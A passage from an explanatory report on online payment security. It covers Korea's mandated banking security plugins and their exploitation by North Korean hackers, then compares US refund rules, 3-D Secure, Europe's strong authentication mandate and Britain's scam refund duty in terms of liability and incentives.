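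The 80 volunteers in the January survey were a small and unrepresentative group. Reviewers asked who they were, but Kim and colleagues could not trace them, so in September the team recruited 261 more people in the same way. Two-thirds of the new group were aged 25 to 34, and only 4 percent had not finished college. About half used a browser other than Internet Explorer when they were not banking, which was very unusual in Korea. The complaints were similar in both surveys. In September, 60 percent felt uncomfortable with Korean services all or most of the time, compared with 69 percent in January, and 84 percent had seen a plugin fail to install. The surveys are good evidence that the plugins irritated people who had something to compare them with, but weaker evidence about older customers who had only ever banked in Korea. They also can't show whether the plugins reduced fraud.

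### The law changed and the programs stayed

Foreign shoppers did more to end the mandate than Korean customers had. In 2014 President Park Geun-hye ordered officials to get rid of ActiveX, citing foreigners who wanted to buy a coat worn by the heroine of a Korean television drama, according to Korea Exposé's *Can Moon Jae-in Really Save S Koreans from ActiveX Hell?* (2017). Foreigners could not pay without a Korean certificate, which they had trouble getting. In 2015 the government removed the legal duty to use certificates and to install security programs. The same year Microsoft introduced Edge, a browser that did not support ActiveX.

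The state certificate kept a privileged legal status for five more years, until a revision of the Digital Signature Act ended it on 10 December 2020 and let private certificates compete on equal terms. The state certificate still exists under the name "joint certificate", and Yun and colleagues found that the change made no difference to the security programs.

The Korea Internet & Security Agency counted 1,644 non-government websites using ActiveX in 2014 and 358 in 2016, a fall of 78 percent. But many sites replaced the plugin with a Windows program that customers had to download, which still shut out people with Macs or phones. In 2017 an interior ministry manager called this replacement unavoidable for compatibility reasons and said the ministry planned to remove both ActiveX and the replacement programs from government websites by 2018. Yun and colleagues found some government services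 still relying on ActiveX years later.

Korean banks kept the plugins partly because they had built their websites around them. The code that calls these programs is tied into each bank's login and transfer systems, so removing a program means rewriting and retesting that code, and risks breaking a service that works. Keeping the program costs the bank little, since customers install it and put up with the slower computer.

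Liability may have mattered more. Korea Exposé reported that the law in 2017 let financial institutions deny customers' claims for losses as long as they kept using the certificate system. The article cites no provision, so the claim needs some caution, but it fits President Moon Jae-in's promise to change the law to make banks more accountable with or without certificates. If the report is right, Korea's rule was nearly the reverse of the American liability shift, because it protected banks that kept the old certificates from claims.

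Customers had some choice of bank, but less than the law suggested. Yun and colleagues checked the websites of all 17 of the country's top-tier banks. Thirteen told customers that they had to install security programs, but two of those let them log in without doing so, leaving 11 that required it. Of the other four, three strongly recommended the programs and one asked customers to install them without explaining why. Customers could therefore use six banks without the programs, but only four according to the websites.

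### How KSA 2.0 works

Browser makers assume that any web page might be hostile. They confine each page to a sandbox, a restricted space from which it cannot open the user's files, watch what she types in other programs or read her computer's serial numbers. The Korean programs need to do several of these things, and without ActiveX their developers needed another way around the sandbox. They found that a web page can still send messages over ordinary web connections to a program on the same computer. KSA 2.0, in use since 2015, works like this:

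1. The customer opens her bank's website, and a script on the page tries to contact the security program on her computer.
2. If nothing answers, the site sends her to a page where she must download and install the program.
3. The program then starts whenever the computer does and runs in the background as a local server, waiting for messages.
4. When she returns to the bank, the page sends requests to the program, which carries them out with access that the page itself does not have, and returns the result.

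The banks use four main types of program. Some manage certificates and some act as firewalls. Anti-keylogging programs scramble what the customer types until it reaches the bank's page, and anomaly detection programs collect details of the customer's computer and network so the bank can notice a suspicious login.

This arrangement can weaken browser security because any page that can reach the local server may be able to use its privileges. The program must verify that each message comes from the bank, and some of the programs Yun and colleagues examined did this poorly or not at all. Even a careful check can fail if an attacker has taken over part of the browser or found a flaw in an approved website. A bug in a local program is also more serious than one in a web page because the program already runs outside the sandbox.

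The programs also weaken the system that tells browsers whether a site is genuine. Each computer keeps a list of authorities it trusts to verify the identity of websites. Ordinary authorities would not issue certificates for a server on a customer's own machine, so each vendor added itself to the list. Anyone who stole a vendor's signing key could then impersonate any website to that vendor's users. Yun and colleagues extracted one key from a program and used it to sign a certificate for google.com. Five of the seven programs left the vendor on the list after customers uninstalled them. Browsers have since relaxed the rule that led vendors to add themselves, so the researchers regard the design as outdated.

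### Nineteen flaws in seven programs

Yun and colleagues studied seven programs that large banks required and found 19 vulnerabilities. Sorted by their main effect, they look like this:

| What an attacker could do | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Switch off or crash a protection | 8 |
| Identify or track the customer or her computer | 4 |
| Record what she typed | 2 |
| Obtain secret keys | 2 |
| Get past a security check | 2 |
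| Run other software on her computer | 1 |

Both keystroke flaws were in anti-keylogging programs, and they let a malicious web page read what the customer typed, even outside the browser. Five of the eight flaws in the first row were memory errors that the team found in Linux versions, so they may matter less to the typical customer, who uses Windows.

The team took its findings to government agencies and vendors in early 2024 and agreed to keep them quiet until May 2025. Vendors patched the flaws they could fix immediately. In many other cases they only limited who could reach the weak function, because a full repair needed changes to every bank's website as well as to the program. Makers of anti-keylogging software acknowledged the design flaw but said existing services depended on the feature. One vendor first blocked only the address the researchers had used in their demonstration, which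 left every other address free to attack, and fixed the flaw properly only after a second report.

Updates reach customers slowly because banks, not the developers, distribute the software. In a comparison of nine institutions offering the same program, an insurance company had a copy from February 2019, while a public service had one from August 2023.

Yun and colleagues surveyed 400 people, matched to Korean internet users by age and gender. Of the 378 who banked online, 97 percent had installed KSA and the rest weren't sure. Fifty-nine percent of all respondents said they did not understand what the programs did. Only 15 percent realised that the programs run all the time, and nobody recognised that some collect data about users' computers, although most large banks require one that does.

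A second study counted the programs directly by having 48 volunteers run a tool that lists such software. The average was nine programs per computer, though one person had 24 and two had none. Twenty-seven volunteers had versions from 2022 or earlier. The volunteers came from the researchers' own institution and social networks, and 44 were in their twenties. They also had to be willing to install another program to take part. The average may not hold for older Koreans, who may bank at fewer places or clean up their computers less often. The 97 percent figure is more reliable, though it relies on people's memories.

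### Attackers use the programs

North Korean hackers have used this software to break into Korean organisations. In March 2023 South Korea's intelligence service announced that they had exploited an outdated version of INISAFE CrossWeb EX, a program for logging in and signing with joint certificates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking... 'Gongdong Injeungseo' Inisafe (Comprehensive)*. Yun and colleagues put the damage from attacks on KSA that year at 61 institutions and more than 10 million computers. The 10 million are probably computers that had the vulnerable program, not computers the hackers entered.

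MagicLine4NX, another certificate program, was the next known target. In Asia Business Daily's *Famous Domestic 'Gongdong Injeungseo Login' Program Breached*, an intelligence official warned that such software keeps running until the user updates or deletes it, so hackers can keep using the same flaw. A customer may have installed it years ago for one transaction and forgotten about it.

Operation SyncHole, a campaign that researchers attribute to the North Korean group Lazarus, hit at least six organisations in 2025. SecurityWeek's *South Korean Companies Targeted by Lazarus via Watering Hole Attacks, Zero-Days* described how the group exploited Cross EX, an application that helps the mandatory security software run with browsers.

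The attacks that became public in July 2026 were larger. The Korean security firm AhnLab (2026) traced them from 2025 through the first half of 2026 and published its report alongside a warning from four government agencies. Attackers planted code on 15 legitimate Korean websites, and a visitor with the vulnerable software could be infected just by opening a page. The Record's *North Korea's Lazarus Group sharing tools with ransomware hackers* (2026) reported that Lazarus had installed spying tools at 72 or more organisations in 2026, including government agencies and cryptocurrency exchanges. The Hacker News (2026) described the 72 cases more cautiously, as organisations where AhnLab had found evidence of related attacks. A ransomware group called Gunra exploited the same flaws to encrypt files and demand payment. One of the affected programs was AnySign4PC, and the Korea Internet & Security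 Agency advised deleting vulnerable copies (The Hacker News, 2026).

Operation FlashHole followed three months later. It affected at least three organisations, in construction, software and communications equipment, according to research by the security firm Kaspersky reported in *Lazarus rises again with new threat campaign* (Gibson, 2026). The researchers think it highly likely that the attackers got in through CrossWeb EX, the program at the centre of the 2023 warning, but have not confirmed it.

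Most of the victims in these cases were not banks. When an engineer at an equipment maker installs a program because her bank requires it, and a spy gets in through that program, her employer bears the loss. The bank has little reason to count that loss when it decides whether to keep the program.

Since late 2025 there have been reports of a government plan to phase out forced installation. Little had visibly changed for customers by July 2026, when The Record described the programs as effectively mandatory for anyone using Korean banking or government services. The Financial Security Institute, one of the agencies behind the July warning, was working to make the software safer. Early in 2026 it began rewarding people who report flaws in software that financial firms use or give to customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Launches 2026 Financial Sector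 Software Vulnerability Reporting Reward Program* (2026). Earlier promises give some reason to doubt the phase-out plan, since customers ended up installing other software after officials removed ActiveX from thousands of websites.

### The case for the programs

Banks and vendors had a real problem to solve, because encrypting the connection doesn't stop a criminal who controls the customer's computer. Korean thieves had already stolen money by recording passwords. Many customers would never install a firewall or antivirus program on their own, so making the software compulsory protected the customers who were least able to protect themselves. Kim and colleagues compared Korean practice with that of two British banks and an American one, and all three also offered antivirus software and a firewall but didn't require them.

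Details about a customer's computer can also help a bank block a transfer that comes from an unexpected country. Unlike a password, the signature is evidence that the customer approved a particular transfer. The interior ministry's manager said in 2017 that no alternative technology could do that job. Some customers value the protection too. In Yun and colleagues' survey, 44 percent rated the programs somewhat or very helpful, while 11 percent thought they were no help at all. However, most respondents did not understand the programs, and 52 percent would not have used them if given the choice.

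The technical case for the plugins is weaker than it looks. A criminal who can record keystrokes can usually interfere with the browser too, so encrypting keystrokes on their way to the browser may gain little. The bank's firewall ran only during the banking session, so malware could wait until the customer logged off. Criminals control their own computers, so they can falsify the details that anomaly detection collects, as Yun and colleagues did on a demonstration site. For signatures, Yun and colleagues point to WebAuthn, a web standard that lets a browser authenticate users with cryptographic keys and needs no extra program.

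None of this proves that the programs failed to reduce fraud. Proving that would require data on fraud losses over time, like the Federal Reserve's, and Kim and colleagues noted in 2011 that Korea did not publish such data.

### Fix the outcome or the mechanism?

Kim and colleagues proposed that regulators use outcome rules, which specify a result, instead of mechanism rules, which specify the technology banks must use. The result they proposed was that customers would not lose money to fraud. As long as banks reimbursed defrauded customers, regulators could leave the choice of technology to the market. They also wanted the government to publish reliable figures on electronic crime, so that people could compare countries and see whether a new technology was worth buying.

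A made-up example shows why this might work. Suppose online fraud at a bank comes to 10 billion won a year, of which customers bear 8 billion and the bank 2 billion. A better login system would cost 3 billion a year and halve the fraud. The bank would save only 1 billion, so it wouldn't buy the system. If it had to refund every loss, it would save 5 billion and would buy it. It would also have a reason to drop any security program that cost more than it saved. Under a mechanism rule, it has no such reason because it must keep the program either way.

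The recommendation has weak points. Customers who always get refunds may take less care, and a few will invent losses. Some upgrades also need everyone to choose the same technology, and the American experience with chip cards suggests this can take a very long time if nobody specifies which one. The liability shift that ended the American stalemate combined the two kinds of rule by naming a technology but letting shops refuse to buy it and pay for the fraud instead.

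The 2011 proposal did not cover the kind of harm done in the attacks of 2023 to 2026. A bank that refunded all its customers' losses would still pay nothing if attackers used the security software it required to spy on a defence supplier whose staff had installed it. To cover that harm, a regulator would have to make banks or vendors liable for damage the software does to third parties, or forbid banks to require it.

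Korea has never really tried the outcome rule. In 2015 the government withdrew the mechanism rule but, if Korea Exposé is right about the law, still protected banks from claims as long as they kept using certificates. Most banks kept their security programs, as one would expect given those incentives. Korean financial regulators still prescribe mechanisms elsewhere. For example, they require firms to separate their internal networks from the internet, though the Financial Services Commission widened the exceptions to that rule in September (*Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026).

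### Slow adoption, or fast adoption of the wrong thing?

By the usual measures, Korea was one of the fastest adopters. The law came in 1999, twenty banks had working services by the end of 2000, and the government ruled out the alternatives in 2002. The United States has still not ruled out alternatives to chip cards.

Building a stronger cipher was a sensible response to the weak encryption that foreign browsers offered in 1998. Signing each transfer was also a good idea, although customers should have kept their keys on hardware that a thief couldn't copy. The original approach became a bad one gradually, as browsers caught up and attackers learned to use the plugins.

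Korea was slow to give up the old system. The legal mandate for certificates lasted 13 years, and the programs are still in use 11 years after it ended. An adoption survey would not have revealed the problem, because 97 percent adoption looks like success. The age of the installed versions was a better warning, and so was a vendor's inability to fix its product without the cooperation of every bank that used it.

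American card companies have a similar problem with the magnetic stripe, though Mastercard has set dates for removing it. Korea also had deadlines, from Microsoft and the government, but they applied to ActiveX, and vendors met them by rebuilding the same programs in another form.

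## What did mandates and refund rules do for online payment security?

In 2011 Kim and colleagues proposed that Korean banks refund victims of fraud and choose their own security technology. American banks had worked under a similar rule for years. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer and co-author of the Korean study, had compared American and British cash machines in the early 1990s to see what difference such a rule made.

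### Cash machines in two countries

In one American case, a bank customer said she had not made a withdrawal, the bank's experts said she must have, and the court believed her. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating (Anderson, *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, 1993). British banks insisted that their systems were never at fault, and told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

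Anderson thought this made British banks careless. Staff were behind some of the thefts, and he estimated that if a bank with 50,000 employees issued cards and PINs through its branches, its staff might steal about two sets every working day. The money usually disappeared from machines near the customer's home, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless. They kept no central record of complaints, so they couldn't see a pattern, and dishonest staff knew they would probably get away with it. American banks paid for disputed withdrawals, which gave them a reason to install cameras and better cryptography. False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

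Anderson later concluded that British banks had spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud. The evidence for this is thin. He had interviewed former bank employees and criminals and read victims' statements. These sources are good for learning how thefts happen, but not for comparing how much two countries' banks spent. He was also advising the plaintiffs in a lawsuit that hundreds of customers had brought against British banks. According to the University of Cambridge's *Economics and Security Resource Page*, the economist Hal Varian wrote that banks suffered less cash-machine fraud where customers had strong rights, but he was probably relying on Anderson's research.

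The banks' own error figures were no more reliable. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. As the lawsuit went on, the figure rose to one in 34,000, about 44 times the earlier rate. Anderson guessed one in 10,000. British banks later limited customers' liability for disputed withdrawals to £50, as Anderson noted in *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems*.

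### How the American refund rule works

Regulation E, a Federal Reserve rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits how much American debit customers can lose. Suppose a customer notices on Monday that her debit card is missing, and a thief has taken $400 by Wednesday. If she tells the bank by Wednesday, she loses at most $50. If she waits another week and the thief takes another $800, she can lose up to $500 of the $1,200. Even if she misses the 60-day deadline for reporting thefts listed on a statement, she is liable for later thefts only if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented them.

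The customer therefore has a reason to check her account, while the bank pays for most thefts she reports promptly. The rule covers transfers she did not authorise, so the bank can usually refuse a refund if a criminal talks her into sending the money herself. American Banker's *The Tech Scene* reported that some observers saw other gaps in the rule that might let banks pass online losses back to customers, though many banks were promising more protection than the rule required. Purchases by AI agents again raise the question of whether the customer authorised the payment.

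### 3-D Secure moves the loss to the issuer

Merchants bore most of the fraud in online shops. Visa and Mastercard offered them a way out called 3-D Secure, which customers knew as Verified by Visa or MasterCard SecureCode. In its original form it worked like this:

1. The customer types her card number into the shop's checkout page.
2. The shop sends the number to Visa or Mastercard and receives a web address in return. It displays the page at that address inside its own checkout.
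3. The page belongs to the issuer, or to a contractor that the issuer has hired. The customer enters a password there.
4. If the password is correct, the shop receives an authorisation code and sends it to its bank with the payment.
5. If the customer later disputes the payment, the issuer generally bears the loss instead of the shop.

The online rule moved losses from merchants to issuers when the issuer had checked the buyer, because the check was the issuer's responsibility. The 2015 chip-card rule moved losses from issuers to merchants who had not upgraded. Both rules rewarded merchants for adopting the better check.

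Many merchants still didn't want 3-D Secure because some customers gave up when a password form appeared. A hypothetical clothes shop might sell $100,000 a month online, make 20 cents of profit on each dollar and lose $300 a month to fraud. 3-D Secure could save it at most $300 a month. If 1.5 percent of its sales were lost at the password page, it would lose $1,500 of sales and $300 of profit, which would cancel the saving.

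It is hard to say how many customers gave up. *Verified by Visa and Mastercard SecureCode are broken*, by the design consultancy cxpartners, reports that 3-D Secure lowered its clients' conversion rates, the share of visitors who buy. The consultancy had watched hundreds of people shop online, but it sells redesigns, so it has an interest in such findings, and its clients are not a random sample of shops. Still, a shop with thin margins wouldn't need to lose many customers before the password cost it more than the fraud.

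### How not to design authentication

3-D Secure spread despite the merchants' doubts, and Verified by Visa alone had 250 million users by 2010. That year Murdoch and Anderson wrote in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* that 3-D Secure might be a textbook example of how not to design an authentication protocol. Other login systems had better technology, they wrote, but few organisations wanted to rely on them because nobody had agreed who would pay when a login was false. 3-D Secure had poor technology, but its rule about losses suited both banks and merchants.

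The 3-D Secure password page appeared inside the shop's page without an address bar, so customers could not see who ran it. When one of the researchers first saw it, he looked up the address and called his bank, which wrongly told him it was a phishing site. The site belonged to the contractor that many British banks used for 3-D Secure.

To save money, most banks let customers choose a password in the middle of their first purchase. Some asked for a date of birth as proof of identity, and others asked for no proof. Criminals copied the form to collect bank details. One bank asked customers to type in their cash-machine PIN, and another invited users to set a new password after two wrong attempts.

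The researchers objected most to the way losses could shift to customers. Customers accepted new terms when they set a password during a purchase, and Royal Bank of Scotland's terms made them financially responsible for all uses of its version. British law protected customers against forged signatures, but not against someone else typing their password. A loss could therefore pass from the merchant to the issuer and then to the customer, who had no say in choosing the technology.

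Murdoch and Anderson wanted banks to show customers the amount and the shop's name and ask them to approve each payment. They thought regulators should let banks pass losses to customers only if the technology gave customers this control. Their recommendations included a product from Cronto, and they disclosed that the company employed Murdoch part-time. Anyone could easily check the faults they found in 3-D Secure.

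They attributed the hurry to rising fraud. British fraud on payments where the card was not present rose 118 percent between 2003 and 2008, to £328.4 million, over half of all British card fraud. Chip cards had made fraud in shops harder, so criminals had moved to the internet, phone and post. Anderson described the European move to chip cards as diverting crime without stopping it.

### Europe's mandate and its extensions

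The European Union's revised Payment Services Directive of 2015 made strong customer authentication a legal requirement rather than the merchant's choice. Payers must prove their identity with two independent factors. For online payments, the check must also produce a code specific to the amount and the payee, much as Murdoch and Anderson had wanted.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's bank regulators, issued the technical standards in 2018, and the duty applied from 14 September 2019. Many shops and banks were not ready for online card payments, so the EBA let national regulators delay enforcement until the end of 2020. That is probably why an EBA (2025) press release dates the requirement to 2020. Britain, which had left the EU by then, postponed full enforcement for online shopping several times, finally to March 2022. Enforcement therefore came more than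 five years after the directive, and later still in Britain.

A mandate does solve the problem of the clothes shop. If every shop has to ask for a second factor, a customer who dislikes it can't avoid it by shopping elsewhere, at least within Europe. The law still has exemptions, because checking every bus fare this way would be slow. They include:

- small payments, including contactless ones in shops
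- fares and tolls at unattended terminals
- payments to recipients on the customer's trusted list, and recurring payments after the first
- transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank
- online payments of up to €500 that a payment firm with low fraud rates has analysed and judged low-risk

Under the mandate, a payment firm that uses an exemption bears the loss if the payment turns out to be unauthorised. This liability shift gives firms a reason to use exemptions carefully.

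Many card payments are exempt from the full check. In 2024 it applied to 64 percent of electronic card spending but only 40 percent of card payments by number, mostly because people tap their cards in shops, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB). Firms also classed 26 percent of online card payments made without the check as outside the rules altogether. The EBA and ECB thought this share high enough to investigate whether firms were applying the law correctly.

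### Did the stronger checks reduce fraud?

In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had twice the fraud rate without strong authentication as with it. For payments with European cards to merchants whose banks were outside the area, the fraud rate by value was three times as high without strong authentication as with it.

Online card payments had a fraud rate of 9.1 basis points, compared with 0.7 for in-person payments. American debit cards on networks that grew out of credit cards lost 8.0 basis points to counterfeiting alone in 2023, although the two sets of figures cover different kinds of cards. European card fraud in shops is now a small problem, and online payments account for 83 percent of card fraud by value.

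These comparisons don't show how much fraud the mandate prevented. Shops and banks don't apply the check at random, and both groups of payments mix online and in-shop purchases, which could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. The full set of figures begins in 2022, when the mandate was already in force, so it can't be used to compare fraud before and after.

The EBA and ECB also report that the card fraud rate was 17 times as high when the payee's bank was outside the area as for domestic payments. They suggest that the missing legal duty may explain this, but it can't explain all of it, because strongly authenticated payments also had much higher fraud rates outside the area than inside.

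Bank transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud on transfers that had the check than on those without it. Banks apply the check to risky transfers and exempt safe ones, such as a customer moving savings between her own accounts, so this comparison is little evidence of whether the check works. The low-risk exemption is better evidence of how firms choose which payments to exempt. In the second half of 2024, online card payments that firms had exempted after a risk analysis had a fraud rate of about 8 basis points, close to the average for all online card payments, though one might expect a lower rate for payments judged safe.

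### Criminals ask the customer to pay

Strong authentication is meant to stop a thief who pretends to be the customer. It does much less against a criminal who phones the customer, pretends to be her bank and persuades her to move her savings to a "safe account", because the real customer makes the payment and passes every check.

Fraudulent bank transfers in the European Economic Area grew by 24 percent in 2024, to €2.5 billion. Cases in which the payer was tricked made up 74 percent of that value, up from 65 percent in 2023. They grew from about €1.3 billion to about €1.85 billion, while other kinds of transfer fraud fell slightly. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion but stayed at about 0.002 percent of all payments because payments grew too.

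Customers bore about 85 percent of fraud losses on transfers and 38 percent of those on cards. The EBA and ECB suspect that some countries treat any payment that passed authentication as authorised by the customer, who would then get no refund. If so, better authentication has shifted losses to customers, as Murdoch and Anderson feared 3-D Secure would.

Transfers are also difficult to reverse. *Review and Commentary on "Closing the Phishing Hole"* (Oliver, 2007), written for the Federal Reserve, describes a 2007 paper in which Anderson argued that fighting fraud by checking identity had run its course and that payment systems should make it easier to cancel payments and recover money. Instant transfers have made both harder. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of instant transfers in Europe grew by 98 percent and the number of fraudulent ones by 175 percent, though the value of the fraud grew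 more slowly than the value of the payments.

### Britain makes banks refund scam victims

Britain calls these frauds authorised push payment scams, and consumers lost £460 million to them in 2023. Most large banks had joined a voluntary refund code. Its members refunded 68 percent of their customers' losses that year, and most other firms refunded far less.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds for scam victims compulsory from 7 October 2024. The customer's bank must normally refund her within five business days, up to £85,000, and may deduct up to £100. The bank that received the money then reimburses half. A bank can refuse a customer who took too little care, unless a vulnerability made it hard for her to protect herself. The duty doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or, usually, transfers between a customer's own accounts.

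Before the new duty, a bank that opened an account for a criminal usually paid nothing when a victim sent money to that account. Similarly, American shops before 2015 could swipe a counterfeit card and leave the issuer with the loss. The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to find out whether the duty changed banks' behaviour.

| | Before the duty | After it |
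|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Share of scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

Allowing for seasonal changes, the value of scams was 21 percent, or £73 million a year, lower in the first year of the refund duty than in 2023. Banks paid about as much in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller total. For every £100 lost before the duty, they refunded £54. Losses then fell to £79, of which they refunded 65 percent, or £51.

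The pattern across firms is better evidence than the total. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by 52 to 94 percent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent, and some did not improve at all. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said the duty was the main reason for its new fraud controls. The worst firms also had the most room to improve, so some of their progress might have happened anyway.

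The duty may not explain the full 21 percent. Scam losses in the first half of 2024, before it began, were already 18 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting's summary of the regulator's data. Frontier Economics treats those months as a transition, since the regulator had published its final rules in December 2023 and banks were preparing. The data fit both a decline unrelated to the duty and early preparation for it, and there is no comparison group because every firm came under the duty at once.

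UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported more scam claims in 2025, but it counts claims when banks close them. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report the scam, so many of those claims were probably for scams that happened before the refund duty began. Because of that delay, nobody yet knows how the duty affected investment scams.

The regulator reports that firms refunded 88 percent of the money lost, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026 (PSR 2026, updated regularly). This is much higher than the 65 percent in the table because it leaves out claims that the banks judged ineligible. The 65 percent is a better guide to a customer's chances of getting her money back after being tricked.

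### Do refunds make customers careless?

Banks objected that customers would take less care if they expected a refund, that criminals would exploit this, and that some customers might invent scams. Payment Expert (2025) reported about 46,000 claims in the first three months of the refund rule, compared with an average of 56,000 in similar periods of 2023, though the regulator warned that definitions had changed. Banks rejected about 3 percent of claims by value because the customer had been careless, and 0.5 percent because they confirmed that the customer was lying. Some banks suspected more lying than they could prove, and said that the standard of care was hard to enforce.

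Only 24 percent of consumers had heard of the refund policy in January 2025, so the objection that refunds make people careless has not had a proper test. It could look stronger in a few years, when more people know about the refunds.

The objection about costs is stronger. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. The £73 million fall in scams exceeds that by £17 million to £29 million. Most firms could absorb the cost, but one firm's refunds rose by an amount equal to 2.6 percent of its revenue.

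The surplus is doubtful if the fraud moved to other kinds of payment. Losses on scam payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the duty caused all of that increase, and if scams that victims haven't yet reported fell as much as reported ones, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits exceed the costs, because scams would probably have grown without the duty. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already rising in 2023.

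### Other ways to divide the loss

About 30 percent of British scam losses begin on online platforms and 31 percent with calls or texts, yet only payment firms owe refunds. Banks complain that they are paying for other companies' failures. Singapore and the EU have tried to share the cost more widely.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, gives banks and phone companies specific duties, such as alerting customers to payments and blocking suspicious texts. If a customer loses money to a phishing site, the bank pays if it failed in its duties. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both did, the customer bears the loss. As with the American chip-card rule, a company avoids the loss by making the required upgrade. The framework doesn't cover victims who knowingly sent the money themselves, the group Britain's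 duty was written for.

In November 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a payment services regulation. The agreement requires a bank to refund a customer tricked by a fraudster posing as that bank, if the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and didn't remove it can owe the banks money.

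In August 2025 South Korea's government announced a plan to go further and make financial firms compensate victims of phone scams, in part or in full, even when the firm had done nothing wrong. That would come close to the refund rule that Kim and colleagues had recommended 14 years earlier.

### Mandate, liability shift or refund duty?

| | Europe's mandate | The liability shift in 3-D Secure | Britain's refund duty |
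|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over five years from law to enforcement | 250 million Visa users by 2010, with no legal deadline | Ten months from final rules to start |
| Fraud reduced | Half the fraud rate on checked card payments, with no before-and-after figures | No reliable figures | Scam losses 21% lower in the first year, partly for other reasons |
| Where fraud moved | Tricked payers, and perhaps exempt payments and merchants outside Europe | Fake password forms | Probably payments abroad, perhaps cryptocurrency |

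The refund duty was the quickest, but it was also the easiest to carry out, because it did not require banks, shops and customers to adopt the same technology, and most large banks were already refunding victims under the voluntary code. Europe's mandate required changes to the checkout at almost every online shop. A fairer comparison for it is the American chip-card rule, which also required new equipment for both banks and shops and took four years from Visa's announcement to the first deadline.

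The rules also differ in what happens when criminals change their methods. The European mandate specifies the check that banks must make, so when criminals began persuading customers to pass it for them, banks could comply while their customers' losses grew. A British bank has to pay for a new kind of scam from the first day, as long as the money stays within the country's payment system, but it can choose how to prevent the losses. British banks have delayed payments, phoned customers and closed the accounts that receive the money. Once the money has left, they seldom get much of it back. In the first year, the victims' banks recovered only 16 percent of the value of the claims they had to refund.

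## Which incentives sped up or slowed these transitions?

British banks worked harder to stop scams once they had to refund the victims. American shops bought chip terminals once counterfeit purchases came out of their own accounts. Korean banks kept their plugins while other organisations paid for the break-ins. One rule of thumb covers most of this behaviour. A bank, shop or website owner upgrades when:

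share of the loss it bears × share of its counterparties already upgraded × yearly loss ≥ yearly cost

The yearly loss is the money everyone loses to the old method's weakness on the transactions this party handles, counting only losses the upgrade could prevent. Chargeback and refund rules decide what share of it the party bears. Its counterparties are those at the other end of its transactions, so a shop needs customers with chip cards and a card issuer needs shops with chip terminals. The yearly cost covers equipment, certification, staff time and any customers who leave because of the extra step. A $500 terminal that lasts five years costs $100 a year before the other expenses.

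The terms on the left are multiplied together, so a single zero is enough to stop an upgrade. Before 2015, American merchants bore almost none of the counterfeit losses, and few terminals could read issuers' chips. The liability shift raised the merchants' share of the losses and let issuers upgrade without waiting for the terminals.

### Ten shops

Suppose counterfeit cards cause $300 a year in losses at each of ten shops, including the part that issuers absorb. A chip terminal would cost the first shop $50 a year, the second $100, and so on up to $500 for the tenth.

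| Share of the loss on the shop | Share of cards with chips | Yearly gain from upgrading | Shops that upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | $0 | 0 |
| Half | Half | $75 | 1 |
| All | Half | $150 | 3 |
| All | All | $300 | 6 |

The third and sixth shops only break even by upgrading, but under the rule that is enough for them to upgrade. The other four, with costs of $350 to $500, are better off keeping their old terminals and paying for the fraud. If equipment became 40 percent cheaper, the tenth shop's cost would fall to $300 and all ten would upgrade. Otherwise, getting all ten to upgrade takes a gatekeeper, a firm that can refuse or mark down those who have not upgraded. If the card network stopped accepting payments from old terminals, the tenth shop would weigh its $500 cost against the profit on all its card sales.

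It isn't obvious that anyone should force these four shops to replace their old terminals. They would spend $1,700 a year to prevent $1,200 of fraud, the kind of trade Cooper and Zywicki warned against. Forcing them is worthwhile only if the old terminals cost other people more than $500 a year, for example because every issuer has to keep a stripe on its cards.

The $300 loss may not stay fixed either, because thieves can move to shops that haven't upgraded. If a third of the fraud prevented at the six upgraded shops moved to the other four, each of those would lose $450 a year, and three of them would then upgrade.

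### Costs that fall on other people

Economists and security engineers studied why people underinvest in security that protects others long before American shops had chip terminals. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* uses Varian's example of a computer owner who might happily pay $100 for software that protects her own machine but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using the machine to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed making network operators pay for attacks that come from their networks, since an operator can press its users to install protection or include it in the subscription.

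Anderson and Moore compared insecure computers to air pollution in *The Economics of Information Security*, because the owner bears only part of the harm. A firm may also keep the savings from a system while others bear some of the losses. For example, banks encourage customers to bank online because it cuts branch costs, even though customers bear part of the resulting fraud losses (Moore and Anderson, 2011).

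Bank customers can't inspect a bank's security, so it is hard for them to punish careless banks by leaving. Anderson and Moore explained the same problem in software, using the economist George Akerlof's imaginary used-car market. Fifty good cars worth $2,000 each and fifty bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Nobody will pay $2,000 for a car that may be bad, so the owners of good cars withdraw them and the price falls towards $1,000. Some Korean customers felt safer with the plugins than they probably were.

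### Waiting for the other side

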